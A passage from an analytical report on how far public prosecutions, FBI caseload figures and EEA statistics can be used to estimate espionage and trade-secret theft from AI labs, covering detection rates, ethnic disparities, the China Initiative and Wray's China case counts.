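The FBI had rejected this sort of criticism before. In March, Congresswoman Grace Meng (2026) wrote to Patel about reports that the bureau had fired at least ten counterintelligence agents and support staff. Ben Williamson, an FBI spokesman, said that the fired agents had acted unethically and that only three had expertise on Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that the bureau "maintains a robust counterintelligence operation" and had "record results in 2025". According to The Independent, Patel's office has also said that counterintelligence arrests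 rose under his leadership from the same period a year earlier.

Other figures support the claim that staff have moved, though they don't measure the gap in counterintelligence. According to data obtained by Senator Mark Warner and cited by The Independent, nearly a quarter of FBI agents spend at least half their time on immigration enforcement. The New Republic's *Trump’s FBI Reassigned a Quarter of Entire Agency onto Immigration* reports that the number of people on immigration cases rose from 279 before January 2025 to more than 6,500 that September. But The Intercept (2026) explains that the larger number includes anyone who spent at least an hour a day on immigration, so it doesn't mean that other work lost 6,500 full-time staff.

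Hacking cases and prosecutions may suffer too. Senator Dick Durbin warned that cuts would halve the staff of the FBI's cyber division, and Patel replied that arrests and convictions had risen, CyberScoop reports. Some national security lawyers and agents also had to redact the Jeffrey Epstein files before their release, according to CNN (2026).

Durbin and Patel could both be right, because an arrest often comes from an investigation that began years earlier. A squad that loses half its agents can keep making arrests in its old cases for some time while opening very few new ones. Charges drop later, when the people who caused the drop may have left.

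Suppose thefts from AI labs rise by 60 per cent over several years while p, the probability that a theft leads to a public charge, falls by half. Charges then fall by 20 per cent, since 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and anyone looking only at charges would conclude that espionage was declining. If the FBI later restaffed the squads, charges would rise even if thefts did not. Halving the staff would not necessarily halve the charges. Supervisors will presumably protect the cases they think most serious, and a case takes relatively little work if the lab hands over a suspect's name and a complete download log. Slow cases with no obvious suspect are more likely to drop out.

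The FBI has diverted agents from espionage cases before. In 1995 the CIA obtained Chinese documents that appeared to show the design of an advanced American nuclear warhead. FBI headquarters sent agents to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico to find the leak, but local supervisors moved them to cases involving gangs, fugitives and crimes on tribal lands. The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies* reports that the investigation went on for years without an arrest.

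More funding won't quickly undo such losses. The Justice Department's *FY 2027 Budget Request at a Glance* proposes 14,190 agent posts at the FBI, up from 12,902, but field offices would still have to assign some of them to counterintelligence. People interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer also said that informants trust a particular agent, so those relationships usually end when the agent leaves.

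### Evidence that a court can hear

Investigators sometimes know who took a secret but can't prove it in court without revealing how they know. Suppose American intelligence learns of a theft at Northlight by listening to calls inside a foreign ministry. If prosecutors played the recording in court, the ministry would learn that its phones are tapped. Investigators can look for other proof, such as Northlight's download logs, but if they find none, the government may well give up on a conviction to protect the phone tap.

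The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 gives judges a way to handle such cases, though it covers only the government's secrets, and separate rules protect the lab's. Before the trial, the defendant has to say which classified information he expects to disclose, and the judge decides, usually in a closed hearing, whether it is relevant and admissible. Prosecutors can then offer to replace it with a summary or a written admission of the facts it would prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself. If it doesn't, and the attorney general still refuses to release the original, the judge will normally dismiss the charges or take a milder step, such as dropping some of them.

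Congress passed the Act to limit "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets at trial so that prosecutors will drop the case, but it has not eliminated the tactic. The FBI arrested Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, in 1999, and The Bulwark lists graymail by his lawyers among the reasons the case collapsed. It also cites a lack of solid evidence, investigators' mishandling of evidence, leaks of his name to the press, and charges that went beyond what prosecutors could prove. Lee pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling classified information and said nobody would have accused him of espionage if he had not been Chinese.

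Prosecutors can foresee these difficulties, so they presumably drop some cases before charging anyone. These cases are more likely to involve state-directed theft, because the best evidence that a government ordered a theft will often come from spying on that government. Prosecutors don't need such evidence to charge an engineer who steals for her own start-up.

### Suspects whom nobody charges

Investigators often have no single suspect. When the FBI reviewed the losses at the nuclear laboratories, Michael Rochford, who later ran its counterespionage section, concluded that thousands of people might have been responsible. An AI lab is smaller, but hundreds of employees may have read the same internal document. If its contents turn up at a foreign company two years later, knowing who had access won't be enough to identify the source.

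Investigators may also identify someone they can't arrest. China and the United States have no extradition treaty, so a hacker who stays in China is safe from an American court. Prosecutors can still announce charges, as they did in 2014 against five Chinese military officers accused of hacking American companies, none of whom has stood trial. Or they can keep a charge sealed and wait for the suspect to travel, and until they unseal it, outsiders can't distinguish the theft from one that nobody noticed. Police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted aviation companies, on a trip to Belgium in April 2018. The American charges became public only in October, after Belgium had handed him over.

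The government may also not want an arrest. Agents who leave a suspect in place can learn who gives him instructions, or feed him false information. They can also warn the lab, which then removes his access. If he is a foreign diplomat, the State Department can expel him. The Bulwark describes a disagreement over this in 2001 between Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, and David Szady, who soon afterwards took charge of its counterintelligence work. Mueller said that counterintelligence was about "espionage, espionage, espionage", which Szady took to mean that he wanted prosecutions to show Congress. Szady preferred to block or trap foreign agents before they did any damage, and from 2002 the bureau moved in that direction. Such prevention leaves few court records, so a low number of charges can even mean that the FBI is doing well.

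### Multiplying the losses

Even moderate losses at each stage can make p small. If each of seven stages passes 70 per cent of the thefts that reach it, only about 8 per cent pass all seven (0.7^7 ≈ 0.08).

The percentages in the table below are invented. Each is the share of thefts reaching a stage that also pass it. One column is for employees who copy files in bulk and make little effort to hide it, and the other is for an intelligence service that works carefully from abroad. The numbers in brackets show how many of 1,000 thefts remain.

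| Stage | Careless insider | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the theft | 60% (600) | 20% (200) |
| The lab recognises it as serious | 80% (480) | 70% (140) |
| The authorities hear of it | 60% (288) | 60% (84) |
| Investigators pursue it | 80% (230) | 90% (76) |
| They find evidence usable in court | 80% (184) | 40% (30) |
| They identify someone prosecutors could charge | 80% (147) | 20% (6) |
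| Prosecutors charge that person publicly | 80% (118) | 50% (3) |

On these figures, p is about 12 per cent for the careless insider and 0.3 per cent for the intelligence service, a nearly fortyfold difference. The service is much less likely to be noticed, to leave usable evidence or to expose its people to arrest, and the difference comes from multiplying these three advantages. It does slightly worse at one stage, because investigators are assumed to be keener to pursue a foreign state.

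Averaging the two columns before multiplying gives the wrong answer. If insiders and the service each commit half the thefts, the average chances of passing the seven stages are 40, 75, 60, 85, 60, 50 and 65 per cent, and their product is 3 per cent. The true figure is 6 per cent, halfway between 12 and 0.3. The product is too low because thefts that are easy to notice are also easy to prove, so cases that survive the early stages have a better than average chance at the later ones. Anyone who estimates p from general rates of detection, reporting and prosecution risks this mistake.

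Using a single p for all thefts also obscures who is missing from the list of public charges. If careless insiders and people working for the intelligence service each committed 1,000 thefts, prosecutors would publicly charge 118 of the insiders and three of the people working for the service. The service would be responsible for half the thefts but only about one charge in forty.

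## How enforcement priorities shape the list of defendants

A list of prosecutions omits thefts that nobody notices or reports. It can also include too many defendants from the groups that investigators watch most closely, and some defendants who turn out not to have stolen anything. In the United States, most of the dispute over these errors concerns defendants of Chinese descent.

### Five times the scrutiny

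Suppose an industry employs 1,000 engineers from each of two groups, A and B, and 2 per cent of each group steal secrets. Investigators randomly pick 500 people from A and 100 from B to examine, and recognise every thief among them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Thieves | 20 | 20 |
| Engineers investigated | 500 | 100 |
| Thieves charged | 10 | 2 |

Group A makes up half the thieves but 83 per cent of the defendants. Anyone who saw only the charges would conclude that its members steal five times as often as other people, and investigators might feel they were right to focus on Group A.

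But the same list could come from another industry where investigators examine 100 people from each group and members of A steal five times as often as members of B. There would then be 100 thieves in A and 20 in B, and investigators would again charge ten and two. The first industry has 40 thieves and the second has 120, but their lists of defendants are identical. To tell them apart, one needs to know what share of investigations in each group finds a thief. In the first industry that share is 2 per cent for both groups, while in the second it is 10 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B. Most investigations are not public, although charges usually are.

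A group can make up most of the defendants even if it is a minority of the workforce. If group A supplied a fifth of the engineers and stole at the same rate as everyone else, but received five times the scrutiny, its members would be 56 per cent of the defendants.

Suppose the investigators in the first industry also wrongly charge one in a hundred innocent people they examine. That adds about five defendants from A and one from B, so a third of the defendants in each group are innocent. Extra scrutiny therefore produces more false charges against A, but it doesn't make a charge against A any more likely to be false. If a larger share of cases against A collapse, there must be another reason. For example, prosecutors may accept weaker evidence against A, or investigators may have run out of suspicious people in A and started examining others in the group.

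### Who faces charges under the Economic Espionage Act

Andrew Chongseh Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, looked for such differences among people charged under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law that created the offenses of trade secret theft and economic espionage. For *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018), he searched the federal courts' electronic records and found 136 cases from 1997 to 2015, with 187 individual defendants. He didn't build the sample from press releases because prosecutors choose which cases to announce. His search missed at least 43 known cases, but he saw no pattern in most of the gaps and treated the cases he found as a random sample. Court records rarely give a defendant's ethnicity, so he inferred it from names and checked doubtful ones against news reports.

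*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) extended the data to 2020, for a total of 190 cases and 276 defendants. Kim worked with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. People of Chinese descent made up 16 per cent of the defendants before 2009 and more than half from 2009 onwards.

These percentages imply that the number of defendants of Chinese descent rose from about 19 in the first twelve years to about 85 in the next twelve, while the number of other defendants fell from about 100 to about 72. More theft for China would not by itself reduce the number of other thieves, so some of the change probably came from investigators shifting their attention, although they may have done so because there was more theft for China to find.

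The outcomes also differed:

| | Chinese names | Western names |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 104 | 137 |
| Never proven guilty of a serious crime | 25% | 11% |
| Average sentence if convicted | 27 months | 12 months |
| Charges announced in a press release | 83% | 51% |

"Never proven guilty" covers defendants who were acquitted, had all charges dropped, or were convicted only of false statements or similar offences that arose from the investigation. Kim describes them as possibly innocent. Some may have been guilty, since prosecutors also drop charges when a judge excludes key evidence or a defendant agrees to testify against someone else. The numbers are also small. In the 2018 sample, the equivalent figure for Chinese defendants was 21 per cent, or only ten people.

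Still, unequal scrutiny alone would not produce this gap. Kim suggests that prosecutors may unconsciously read ambiguous evidence as proof when the suspect fits their idea of a spy. They may also charge some suspects before the evidence is solid, for fear that those suspects will leave for a country that won't extradite them. Kim found little support for that fear, since one of 249 defendants released on bail fled. But courts don't release the defendants they think most likely to flee, and the figure leaves out suspects who left before being charged.

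*Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021) tested for ethnic prejudice in prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act. According to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, defendants of Chinese heritage faced more counts on average, but their cases more often ended in dismissal or acquittal. Share prices also reacted less when the person accused of stealing from a listed company was of Chinese descent. Investors may have found those accusations less credible or thought the secrets less valuable.

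Among defendants with Chinese or Western names, 43 per cent had Chinese names, but a researcher who compiled a list of cases from the department's press releases would get about 55 per cent.

Kim's data can also omit false accusations. In 2015 agents arrested Xi Xiaoxing, the chair of Temple University's physics department, and prosecutors accused him of emailing the design of a secret device called a pocket heater to China. The drawings showed a different device, which was already in a public patent, and prosecutors dropped the case. They had charged him with wire fraud, so a search for Economic Espionage Act cases misses his. It would also miss a real theft that prosecutors charged as fraud, and Kim suspects that some prosecutors avoided espionage charges because the Justice Department's internal rules for them were stricter.

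### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage linked to China. It began too late to explain the change in Kim's figures around 2009, but it gave prosecutors a new reason to look for Chinese cases. John Demers, who led it, told the department's regional offices that one case each "would be great", two would be "very impressive", and an office with none would "get there next year".

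Carol Lam, a former US attorney in San Diego, quotes these remarks in a commentary published with Kim's 2021 study. She explains that prosecutors always have more potential cases than they can handle and usually choose the strongest and most important. Under a target, officials instead decide first that there should be more cases of a certain kind and then have to find them. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the department set up task forces to pursue large bank frauds. These frauds proved hard to prosecute, and the task forces filled their statistics with small thefts by bank tellers.

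The China Initiative's cases were similarly mixed. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, compiled from court records and Justice Department announcements. Only 19 cases, about a quarter, included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and some of those alleged trade secret theft but not economic espionage. Nearly nine in ten of the individual defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of all defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted, but many of the others were awaiting trial or living beyond the reach of American courts, so that share is not a success rate. After the reporters sent the department questions, it removed 39 defendants from its web page, including some whose cases had failed.

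Many of the remaining cases accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding. By September 2021 the department had prosecuted 12 people at academic institutions and convicted four, according to *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (Los Angeles Times, 2021). Rowe, a legal scholar, examined the cases against professors in an article for the *William & Mary Law Review* and found that prosecutors had not charged any of them with economic espionage. In January 2022 a judge dismissed all charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, after prosecutors concluded that they could not sustain them (Thomas, 2022). Even a conviction for hiding a job would not have been evidence of theft, since a scientist can do that without stealing anything from their main employer.

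Labels can make the confusion worse. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *DOJ China Related Cases Since January 2018* (2020) lists a software engineer charged with theft of trade secrets under the heading "Economic Espionage". Counting the entries under that heading would therefore overstate how often prosecutors alleged a benefit to a foreign state.

The department closed the programme in February 2022 and moved its work into a broader strategy that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. Ding's uploads began three months later, so his case was never part of the programme.

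### What the 80 per cent figure measures

The China Initiative's web page has probably the most familiar statistics in this debate (Department of Justice, 2020). About 80 per cent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions "allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state", and about 60 per cent of its trade secret theft cases have at least some connection to China. The page still had the same figures in November 2021.

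The 80 per cent figure covers only economic espionage cases, so it leaves out thefts for American rivals. It measures how often prosecutors name China when they allege a foreign state's involvement, not China's share of all trade secret theft. Kim's count of both crimes is more useful for estimating that share. In it, 46 per cent of defendants allegedly stole for a beneficiary in China, which might be a private company, and 42 per cent for one in the United States.

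Kim's sample has only 31 people charged with economic espionage in 24 years, and a 2020 department review, reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, counted five such cases since the China Initiative began. With so few cases, China's share depends heavily on the period. The Washington Times (2020) quotes a department official who put it at more than 90 per cent since 2011. The lower figure doesn't show that Chinese espionage had declined.

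And it is a share of allegations. Ding's prosecution still belongs in it, although the judge acquitted him of economic espionage.

### Reasons to expect many Chinese cases

China may well account for a large share of the thefts. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes Chinese state programmes that recruit experts abroad. Project 111, which began in 2006, aimed to bring in 1,000 foreign experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes. The Thousand Talents Program followed in 2008, and ITIF argues that economic espionage was a significant part of it. Joining such a programme is not theft, and universities long encouraged international work of this kind. But offers of money and laboratories give some people with access to foreign technology a motive to bring secrets along, and investigators would be negligent to ignore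 that.

Another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), has concluded that Chinese espionage incidents "far outnumber" those of any other country. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 incidents, of which 74 per cent date from 2010 or later. CSIS acknowledges that the increase may partly reflect greater attention and a government more willing to blame China publicly. The survey covers only incidents linked to China, so it can't show how China compares with other countries.

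James Mulvenon, a specialist on China, criticises Kim's method in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, arguing that the important variable is nationality, not ethnicity. Kim's data give this some support. About half the defendants of Chinese descent were foreign nationals, compared with 2 per cent of those with Western names, so a comparison of ethnic groups is partly a comparison of citizens with foreigners. The share never proven guilty was 31 per cent among Chinese Americans and 25 per cent among all defendants of Chinese descent, which means that cases against the foreign nationals failed less often. We would expect this if links to China predict theft and investigators sometimes treated Chinese ancestry as such a link.

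Differences between the cases might explain some of the other disparities. Kim could not control for the value of what defendants stole, so those of Chinese descent may have received longer sentences because they took more valuable secrets. The higher rate of failed prosecutions is harder to explain this way, unless thefts for foreign companies are also harder to prove.

A charge can fail even when something was stolen. A judge may accept that a theft took place but doubt its purpose, as in Ding's case.

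### Two outcomes from 2026

On 13 July, six days after the trial began, the Justice Department dropped its case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group accused of stealing DuPont's process for making a white pigment. It was the first prosecution of a Chinese state-owned company under the Economic Espionage Act, and prosecutors can't bring the charges again. They gave no reason, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A count of outcomes would record the case as a failure, but its collapse does not undo a jury's 2014 conviction of Walter Liew, a California engineer, over the same secrets. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals and Company Found Guilty* describes trial evidence that the Chinese government had told Liew it had made the technology a priority.

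On 24 November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of racketeering, the charge prosecutors had used to portray theft as its way of doing business. *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) reports that Huawei blames isolated episodes involving a few employees and will appeal. The alleged victims included Cisco, T-Mobile and Motorola, and the copying of Cisco's source code dates back more than twenty years. A list sorted by date of conviction would put all these episodes under 2026, though the verdict is almost no evidence of how much theft took place that year. The jury also did not have to decide whether the Chinese government had directed any of the theft.

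### Correcting the count for AI labs

Of the three criminal cases involving AI labs or Google files, only Ding's has an alleged link to China. Three cases are too few to tell whether China accounts for anywhere near 80 per cent of thefts from AI labs.

Unfounded charges make little difference to an estimate of the total compared with the uncertainty about p, the probability of a public charge. In Kim's sample, 18 per cent of defendants of all backgrounds were never proven guilty of a serious crime. If the same were true of AI cases, and all those people were innocent, ten charges would represent about eight real thefts.

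Unequal scrutiny has a larger effect, because it gives each group a different p. In the first imaginary industry, p was 50 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B, or 30 per cent overall. Dividing each group's charges by 30 per cent gives about 33 thieves in A and 7 in B, although each group had 20. The total of 40 is correct, but anyone using the estimate to decide whom to watch would watch group A too much and group B too little.

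## What the FBI's China caseload figures measure

For several years the FBI said it had about 2,000 open investigations linked to China. These covered many sorts of conduct in every industry, and the bureau doesn't appear to have published how many concern AI. The figure therefore doesn't by itself show a large hidden campaign against AI labs, even though it is at least a thousand times the number of charged thefts from them in the middle count.

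### Seven statements

The totals come from Christopher Wray, who directed the FBI from 2017 until January 2025. The table takes the wording of his July 2020 speech at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, from *FBI director Christopher Wray on China* (Wray, 2020). Its sources for his other remarks are the Taipei Times (2019), Axios (2020), Defense One's *FBI Opens a Case on Chinese Activity 'Every 10 Hours'* (2021), ClearanceJobs (2022), and, for the two from 2023, The Daily Signal's *'A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing'* and CBS News. "PRC" stands for the People's Republic of China.

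| Date | Where Wray spoke | Open investigations | Pace or trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Senate Judiciary Committee | "probably about a thousand-plus" into attempted theft of intellectual property, "almost all leading back to China" | None given |
| June 2020 | Fox News | More than 2,000 with links to the Chinese government (paraphrase) | Economic espionage investigations up roughly 1,300% in a decade (paraphrase) |
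| July 2020 | Hudson Institute | "nearly 5,000 active FBI counterintelligence cases", of which "almost half are related to China" | A new China case "about every 10 hours" |
| April 2021 | Senate Intelligence Committee | "over 2,000 investigations that tie back to the Chinese government" | Economic espionage: "a 1,300 percent increase over the last several years" |
| January 2022 | Reagan Library | "over 2,000" counterintelligence cases involving China | A new case "every 12 hours" |
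| 2023 | Homeland security conference | "2,000 or so PRC-related counterintelligence investigations" | None given |
| October 2023 | CBS | "somewhere in the order of 2,000", "just related to the Chinese government's effort to steal information" | None given |

Wray's figures counted different things at different times. In 2019 he counted investigations into attempted theft of intellectual property, including counterproliferation cases, which aim to stop the spread of weapons and the technology for making them. From 2020 he usually counted every investigation with a link to China. In October 2023 he counted investigations of stolen information.

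Much of the apparent doubling of the caseload between the first two rows probably comes from the wider definition. The rows are eleven months apart, and at one new case every ten hours, the FBI would have opened only about 800 cases in that time. Even if it had closed none, a caseload of 1,000 would have reached only 1,800.

The two statements from 2023 are also hard to reconcile. If the FBI had about 2,000 counterintelligence investigations on China and about 2,000 on the theft of information, then nearly all of its China investigations were about such theft. Yet Wray told the New York Times that the China cases also covered efforts to recruit informants, hack into systems and harass dissidents, according to NTD's *US Intelligence Workforce Is 'Vastly Outnumbered' by China's*. He introduced the October figure with "probably", and he may have applied a familiar number to the subject of the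 interview. "Information" is also much broader than trade secrets, since it could include military plans and personal records.

Others then narrowed Wray's words further. UPI reported in July 2020 that nearly half of the counterintelligence cases were related to China's alleged theft of information, though Wray had said only that they were related to China. The Hudson Institute, which had hosted him, changed his new "counterintelligence case" every ten hours to an "espionage investigation" in its newsletter *Weekend Reads* (2020). In 2022 ClearanceJobs compared the 2,000 China cases with "over 5,000" from 2020 and saw an improvement, but the 2020 figure covered all countries.

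### What a China case can include

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, and much of it has nothing to do with stolen technology. Defense One's 2021 article mentions Fox Hunt, the covert harassment of Chinese people living in the United States and elsewhere. Wray's examples in his 2020 speech included the theft of personal data on 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax and an intelligence officer who posed as a headhunter to approach a US military intelligence specialist. Defense One's *FBI Opens a China-Related Counterintelligence Investigation Every 10 Hours* reports that he also described a scientist who pleaded guilty to stealing secrets from an American petroleum company. Of these examples, only the petroleum case closely resembles Ding's theft from Google.

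The FBI can open a case without having found an offence. Under the attorney general's guidelines, agents can open a preliminary investigation based on an allegation, but they need specific facts to open a full one. Wray's published remarks don't make clear whether he counted preliminary investigations.

Suppose a consultancy offers a researcher at the fictional lab Northlight $5,000 for a short paper on training methods. She becomes suspicious and calls the FBI. Agents may well open a file, although Northlight has lost nothing. If they discover that the consultancy approached people at four other companies, they might open four more files or put everything in the first. The FBI would then have one or five files, even though nothing was stolen from any of the companies.

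Wray told senators in 2021 that the FBI wasn't opening these cases for lack of other work. Each case takes up agents' time, so 2,000 of them are some evidence that agents saw many things worth checking. But what agents consider worth checking depends partly on what their superiors ask for, and Wray gave every figure up to January 2022 while the China Initiative was under way.

### One new case every ten hours

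A year has 8,760 hours, so one new case every 10 hours is 876 a year, and one every 12 hours is 730. As long as the number of open cases is steady, these rates also reveal how long a case lasts:

average time open = number of open cases ÷ number opened per year

With 2,000 cases open and 876 opened each year, a case stays open for about 2.3 years on average. At the slower pace of 2022, the average is 2.7 years. It is also 2.7 years at 876 cases a year if "almost half" of nearly 5,000 means about 2,400 open cases.

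This average could combine very different kinds of cases. If agents closed three quarters of their files after six months, the rest would have to stay open for between seven and eight years for the average to reach 2.3 years. Old files would then make up most of those open on any given day, even though agents closed most files early and without result.

The formula doesn't work while a caseload is growing or shrinking fast. Wray's totals hardly changed between June 2020 and 2023, although "over 2,000" could mean 2,050 or 2,900. If the total was steady, the FBI was closing about as many files as it opened, 700 to 900 a year.

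The figure "every 10 hours" is the rate at which the FBI opened new cases, not the rate at which China spies on America. The change from 10 hours to 12 means the FBI opened about a sixth fewer cases, which could be due to less spying, fewer agents or fewer tips.

### A 1,300 per cent rise from an unknown number

A rise of 1,300 per cent multiplies a number by 14, so the FBI could have gone from one economic espionage case to 14, or from 100 to 1,400. None of the reports of Wray's remarks includes the starting number, but his totals limit how large it could have been. If all of the roughly 2,400 China cases in July 2020 had concerned economic espionage, the FBI would have started with about 170. If only 1,000 of them did, it would have started with about 70. Either number is small for a country the size of the United States, and a small starting number makes a large percentage rise much easier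 to reach.

The period is also unclear. In 2020 Wray said the rise had taken place over the past decade, but in 2021 he gave the same percentage for "the last several years". A fourteenfold rise requires growth of about 30 per cent a year over ten years, or 70 per cent a year over five. He was probably repeating an old calculation and describing the period loosely.

### Why the FBI's other count is so much smaller

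The FBI and the Justice Department also report to Congress on their work against counterfeiting, piracy and trade secret theft, mostly under a 2008 law called the PRO IP Act. The table's figures come from the FBI's *PRO IP Act Annual Report 2014*, a similar FBI report for 2015, and the Justice Department's *PRO IP Act Annual Report FY 2022* and *PRO IP Act Annual Report FY 2023*. The FY 2023 report seems to be the latest available. The figures cover all industries and countries, for fiscal years ending 30 September.

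| Fiscal year | Open intellectual property investigations | Of these, trade secret theft | Cases charged with economic espionage (§ 1831) | Cases charged with trade secret theft (§ 1832) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 357 | 102 | Not given | Not given |
| 2015 | 317 | 91 | Not given | Not given |
| 2022 | 132 | 53 | 0 | 6 |
| 2023 | 113 | 44 | 0 | 5 |

The FBI's trade secret investigations fell by 57 per cent between 2014 and 2023. Its whole intellectual property caseload fell by 68 per cent, so the FBI seems to have cut back intellectual property work in general. The decline in trade secret investigations is therefore poor evidence that people were stealing fewer secrets.

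Most of the 44 investigations in 2023 were probably not among Wray's 2,000, so the two figures don't show that only about 2 per cent of China cases concern trade secrets.

The FBI used different agents for intellectual property cases and economic espionage. In its 2014 report, it described about 32 agents dedicated to intellectual property as "separate from, and in addition to" 112 agents who investigated economic espionage. It also wrote that its cyber, counterintelligence and criminal divisions had "worked separately" on stolen trade secrets, and that it had begun an initiative to coordinate them. It said again in 2015 that the economic espionage agents were separate. In the 2022 report, counterintelligence agents and trade secret theft investigators still appear as two groups who talk to each other.

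These passages are about staff, and none explicitly excludes counterintelligence files from the count, but the workloads also suggest that those files were left out. In 2014 the FBI had about 11 intellectual property investigations for each dedicated agent. If the 112 economic espionage agents had only a third as many each, they would have had about 400 cases in total, four times the number of trade secret investigations in the report. And the thousand-plus investigations of attempted theft that Wray described in 2019 could hardly have been part of a programme that had 317 cases of all kinds in 2015 and 132 in 2022.

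So the reports almost certainly omit most counterintelligence files, which would explain the gap even if both numbers are correct. But they do include some cases with foreign links. The 2014 report covers the prosecution of Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine company, over source code from an American supplier. It also covers more ordinary thefts by employees. A Microsoft worker leaked unreleased Windows software to a blogger in France, and an engineer planned to start a business in India with stolen syringe designs.

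### How many files lead to charges

The two kinds of case also seem to end differently. The FBI started fiscal 2015 with 357 intellectual property investigations, opened 65 and finished with 317, so it must have closed about 105 (357 + 65 − 317). It recorded 39 indictments and similar charges that year, more than one for every three investigations closed.

The closest comparison between the FBI's China investigations and criminal charges covers fiscal 2022 and 2023. If the FBI opened an investigation every 12 hours and the number open stayed steady, it closed about 1,460 in those two years. Prosecutors charged 11 cases of trade secret theft in the same period and none of economic espionage. Even if all 11 came from China investigations, that is fewer than one for every hundred investigations closed.

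The comparison is rough because the Justice Department's table may miss cases in which prosecutors charged only a conspiracy, and because a China file can end in some other charge or in a suspect's removal from the country. It still suggests that few China files will lead to trade secret prosecutions. The ratio doesn't estimate p, however, because many of these files don't involve a theft.

Prosecutors turn down many of the cases investigators bring them. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, US attorneys' offices received 221 intellectual property matters of all kinds and charged 63 cases, or about 29 per cent. There is no sign of a later surge in trade secret charges. For fiscal 2026, TRAC lists six prosecutions for trade secret theft and three convictions.

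### What the FBI has published since 2025

Kash Patel, the current director, has used different measures. He told a Senate subcommittee in May 2025 that the FBI had active China counterintelligence investigations in all 55 of its field offices, but he gave no total (Patel 2025, *Statement of Kash Patel*). His statement would be true even if each office had only one such investigation. In September he repeated it and added that the bureau had arrested 59 foreign intelligence operatives since 20 January for spying or smuggling dangerous substances. That figure covers all hostile countries, not just China.

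The following May, Patel (2026), in another *Statement of Kash Patel*, reported that counterintelligence arrests had risen by 42 per cent in 2025, again without giving a starting number. He reported 62 removals from the country so far in 2026 under the bureau's China programme, but again gave no caseload total. He also reported charges against seven Chinese researchers accused of trying to smuggle biological materials into the United States, five of whom the authorities had deported.

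The most recent total is Wray's from October 2023, and it could be well out of date. Agents may be opening fewer cases now if counterintelligence squads are as short of staff as Lucas reported in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (2026).

### The new duty to report case numbers

Better figures should now exist, because a law of 18 December 2025, codified as 50 U.S.C. § 3111a, requires the FBI's director to send case counts every year to the congressional intelligence committees and the Judiciary Committees of both houses. The section, *Annual Report on Federal Bureau of Investigation Case Data*, lists nine categories, including China counterintelligence cases, cases of espionage or leaks, and China "cyber national security cases". For each category, the director must report the numbers of active cases, unique cases and cases opened during the fiscal year.

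The first report was due by 17 January 2026 and had to cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It had to be unclassified, though the FBI could add a classified annex. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, and neither the FBI nor the committees appear to have published it by early December 2026. The next one is due in early 2027.

With two consecutive reports, a reader could answer several questions that Wray's remarks leave open. The reader could work out how many China cases the FBI had closed, as with the intellectual property figures for 2015, and then how long cases usually last. The count of unique cases may be meant to keep the same case from being counted several times, but the law doesn't define the term.

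The reports would contain much less information about AI labs, because the law doesn't require a breakdown by industry or type of conduct. A network intrusion at a lab might appear under cyber cases, while the recruitment of an employee would more likely appear under counterintelligence. An employee's theft for a Chinese start-up could fall under counterintelligence or under the criminal intellectual property programme, which isn't one of the nine categories. Even the members of Congress who receive the reports couldn't calculate the number of AI cases from the required figures.

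### The share that concerns AI labs

Nothing published justifies assigning a specific share of the China caseload to AI labs. In 2020 Wray named aviation, robotics, agriculture and health care as targets of Chinese economic espionage, and in 2023 he gave CBS a similar list that also included biotechnology and academic research. Neither list includes AI companies, but both were lists of examples, so the omission is only weak evidence that such cases were rare.

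Patel's 2026 statement includes one AI case, Ding's, which he presented as the FBI's first AI-related economic espionage conviction. Three months later, the judge overturned the economic espionage part of the verdict. Even this case was probably not in any of Wray's totals. The theft was complete when Wray spoke to CBS, but Google noticed nothing until two months later, so the FBI presumably had no file on it. The other two criminal cases on the list of public cases have no alleged link to China, so they wouldn't belong in a China caseload.

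At least one of the 2,000 files very likely concerned an AI lab, but no published figure shows how many did. The caseload can't serve as a minimum or a maximum for the number of thefts, because agents open many files in which nobody has stolen anything and don't open files on thefts that nobody has noticed.

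## Weighing claims from classified and anonymous sources

Intelligence agencies know of some espionage that never appears in a charge or a caseload figure. Anonymous officials disclose a little of it, usually through a newspaper, but the public can't inspect the evidence. Readers can still judge roughly how much such a claim should change an estimate.

### Six questions to ask

1. What exactly is the claim? A person can talk to a spy agency without working for it, and can work for it without stealing anything. Headlines tend to call all of this spying.
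2. Who could know it? An official who has read an intercepted message is better placed than one who heard about it in a meeting. Some things may be hard for anyone to know, such as why the person sent the message.
3. Do several reports share a source? Ten articles that cite one newspaper are one report. Two newspapers with separate informants may still depend on the same classified memo.
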